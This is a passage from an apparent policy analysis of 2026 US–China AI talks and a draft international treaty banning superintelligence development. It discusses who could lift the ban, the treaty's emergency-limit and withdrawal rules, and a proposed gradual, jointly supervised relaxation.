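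In September the US and Chinese governments published nearly identical texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The two governments established the dialogue to discuss AI's risks and benefits, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name does not mean that the talks are specifically about superintelligence.

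The best-known result of Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Neither side has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even if both countries honour the agreement, either could still build a superintelligence.

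The leaders also left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The draft treaty would reverse this policy. The United States would normally have to let China buy AI chips and rely on inspectors to check how China used them.

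Scher and colleagues expect governments to build up to a treaty in stages. The incident channel resembles part of their second stage, in which the two countries would also warn each other before large training runs and exchange confidential reports on their most important systems. Neither step would require anyone to stop developing AI. Trump and Xi could discuss them at their next meeting, due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

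### Who would decide to lift the ban?

The draft treaty has no end date, and none of its articles sets conditions for lifting the ban. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest some. Researchers would need a track record of several years in solving the problem of making AI do what people intend, and would have to agree that their methods work for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse, and a single, internationally monitored project would do the development. World leaders might also require solutions to mass unemployment or the concentration of power.

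The Executive Council would decide whether to lift the ban. Because it needs consensus, either the United States or China could keep the ban in force indefinitely, even if almost every scientist wanted to lift it. If both wanted to build superintelligence, they could agree to lift the ban the next day. Other members could make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years, but they could not stop the two governments.

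If someone discovered a much more efficient training method, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the limits, but only for 30 days. After that, under the consensus rule, one veto would restore the old limits, even though they might no longer be safe. A safer rule would keep an emergency limit in force until the Council agreed to remove it.

A country could also leave, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Other members could still attack its data centres if it started building superintelligence. These terms might deter a small country but would be very hard to impose on the United States or China, so either could in practice end the ban early.

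Even if both governments acted in good faith, they would face Dean Ball's objection that a ban obstructs the research needed to lift it. The draft lets officials approve larger training runs for safety evaluations, which only partly answers this objection.

The Council could relax the ban gradually. It might let one supervised project use ten times the normal limit, after researchers had published predictions of how the new model would behave. The limit would stay there unless the predictions were right and independent scientists from other member countries had published their own assessment, in which case the project could take another step. The permission could expire after a year unless both governments renewed it, so neither could continue alone. The model would still exist after the permission expired, so the project would have to keep it in a facility that both countries guarded.
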